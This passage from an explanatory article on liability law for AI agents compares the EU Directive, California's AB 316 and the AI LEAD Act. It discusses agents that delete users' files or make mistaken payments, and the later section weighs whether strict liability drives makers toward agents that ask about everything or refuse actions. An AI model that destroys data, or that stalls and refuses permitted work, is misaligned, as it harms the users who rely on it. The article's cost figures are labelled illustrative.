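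The AI Act does not meet the need for compensation, because its fines go to a public authority and not to the people who lost files. Kokalari had also led Parliament's work on a package that delayed a core part of the Act. But van Sparrentak's charger example is also weak, because the new Directive already treats a defective agent much like a defective charger when it injures someone or destroys private data. The case for another law is stronger for professional files, lost money and harm during testing. The best argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the Directive to an AI agent, so nobody knows how large those gaps will be in practice.

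### Two American texts

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It would rule out the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, which is how the Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada's position. The statute creates no new liability. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame the user under comparative fault.

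AB 316 also covers those who use AI, so it can work against an agent's owner. If a rental company sued PocketOS in California over lost bookings, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still blame the companies that made the agent.

The AI LEAD Act is closer to the European approach. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous products. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability. As introduced, its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it could cover the mistaken payment that the Directive leaves out. The bill will lapse in early January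 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Would makers build agents that ask too much?

The usual objection to strict liability is that a maker who must pay for an agent's harmful actions, but not for wasted time or withheld help, will build an agent that refuses or asks about everything. Article 13(2) partly supports this objection, because each approval a user clicks could be evidence that the user was at fault.

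For deletions, though, asking the user first is a poor way to save money. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 deletion requests a year and misreads 0.1% of them, and each of those 100 errors costs the maker €800, or €80,000 in total. If a prompt before every deletion caught 13.6% of the errors, the share of Anthropic's testers who caught the dangerous command, it would save €10,880 but interrupt users 100,000 times. A bin that kept deleted files for a month would save €72,000 if nine in ten users noticed the error in time, and would interrupt nobody. All these figures except the 13.6% are invented, but the Directive does give makers a reason to prefer the bin, since a user who can restore the files at no cost has usually suffered no material loss. How strong that reason is will depend on the courts. If they reduce awards whenever a user has clicked yes, makers will add prompts.

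Refusals are a harder problem, because some actions can't be undone. A large company can insure itself and spread the cost over millions of subscriptions, but a one-person firm may simply remove the risky feature. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app of his own, thinks the new liability matters more to small software businesses than the AI Act does. The limits on what users can claim protect such firms from the largest bills, at the expense of people like the translator, whose work files are excluded. She may still benefit, because an agent often can't tell work files from private ones, and a maker that adds a bin for deleted files to protect photographs will probably protect hers too.
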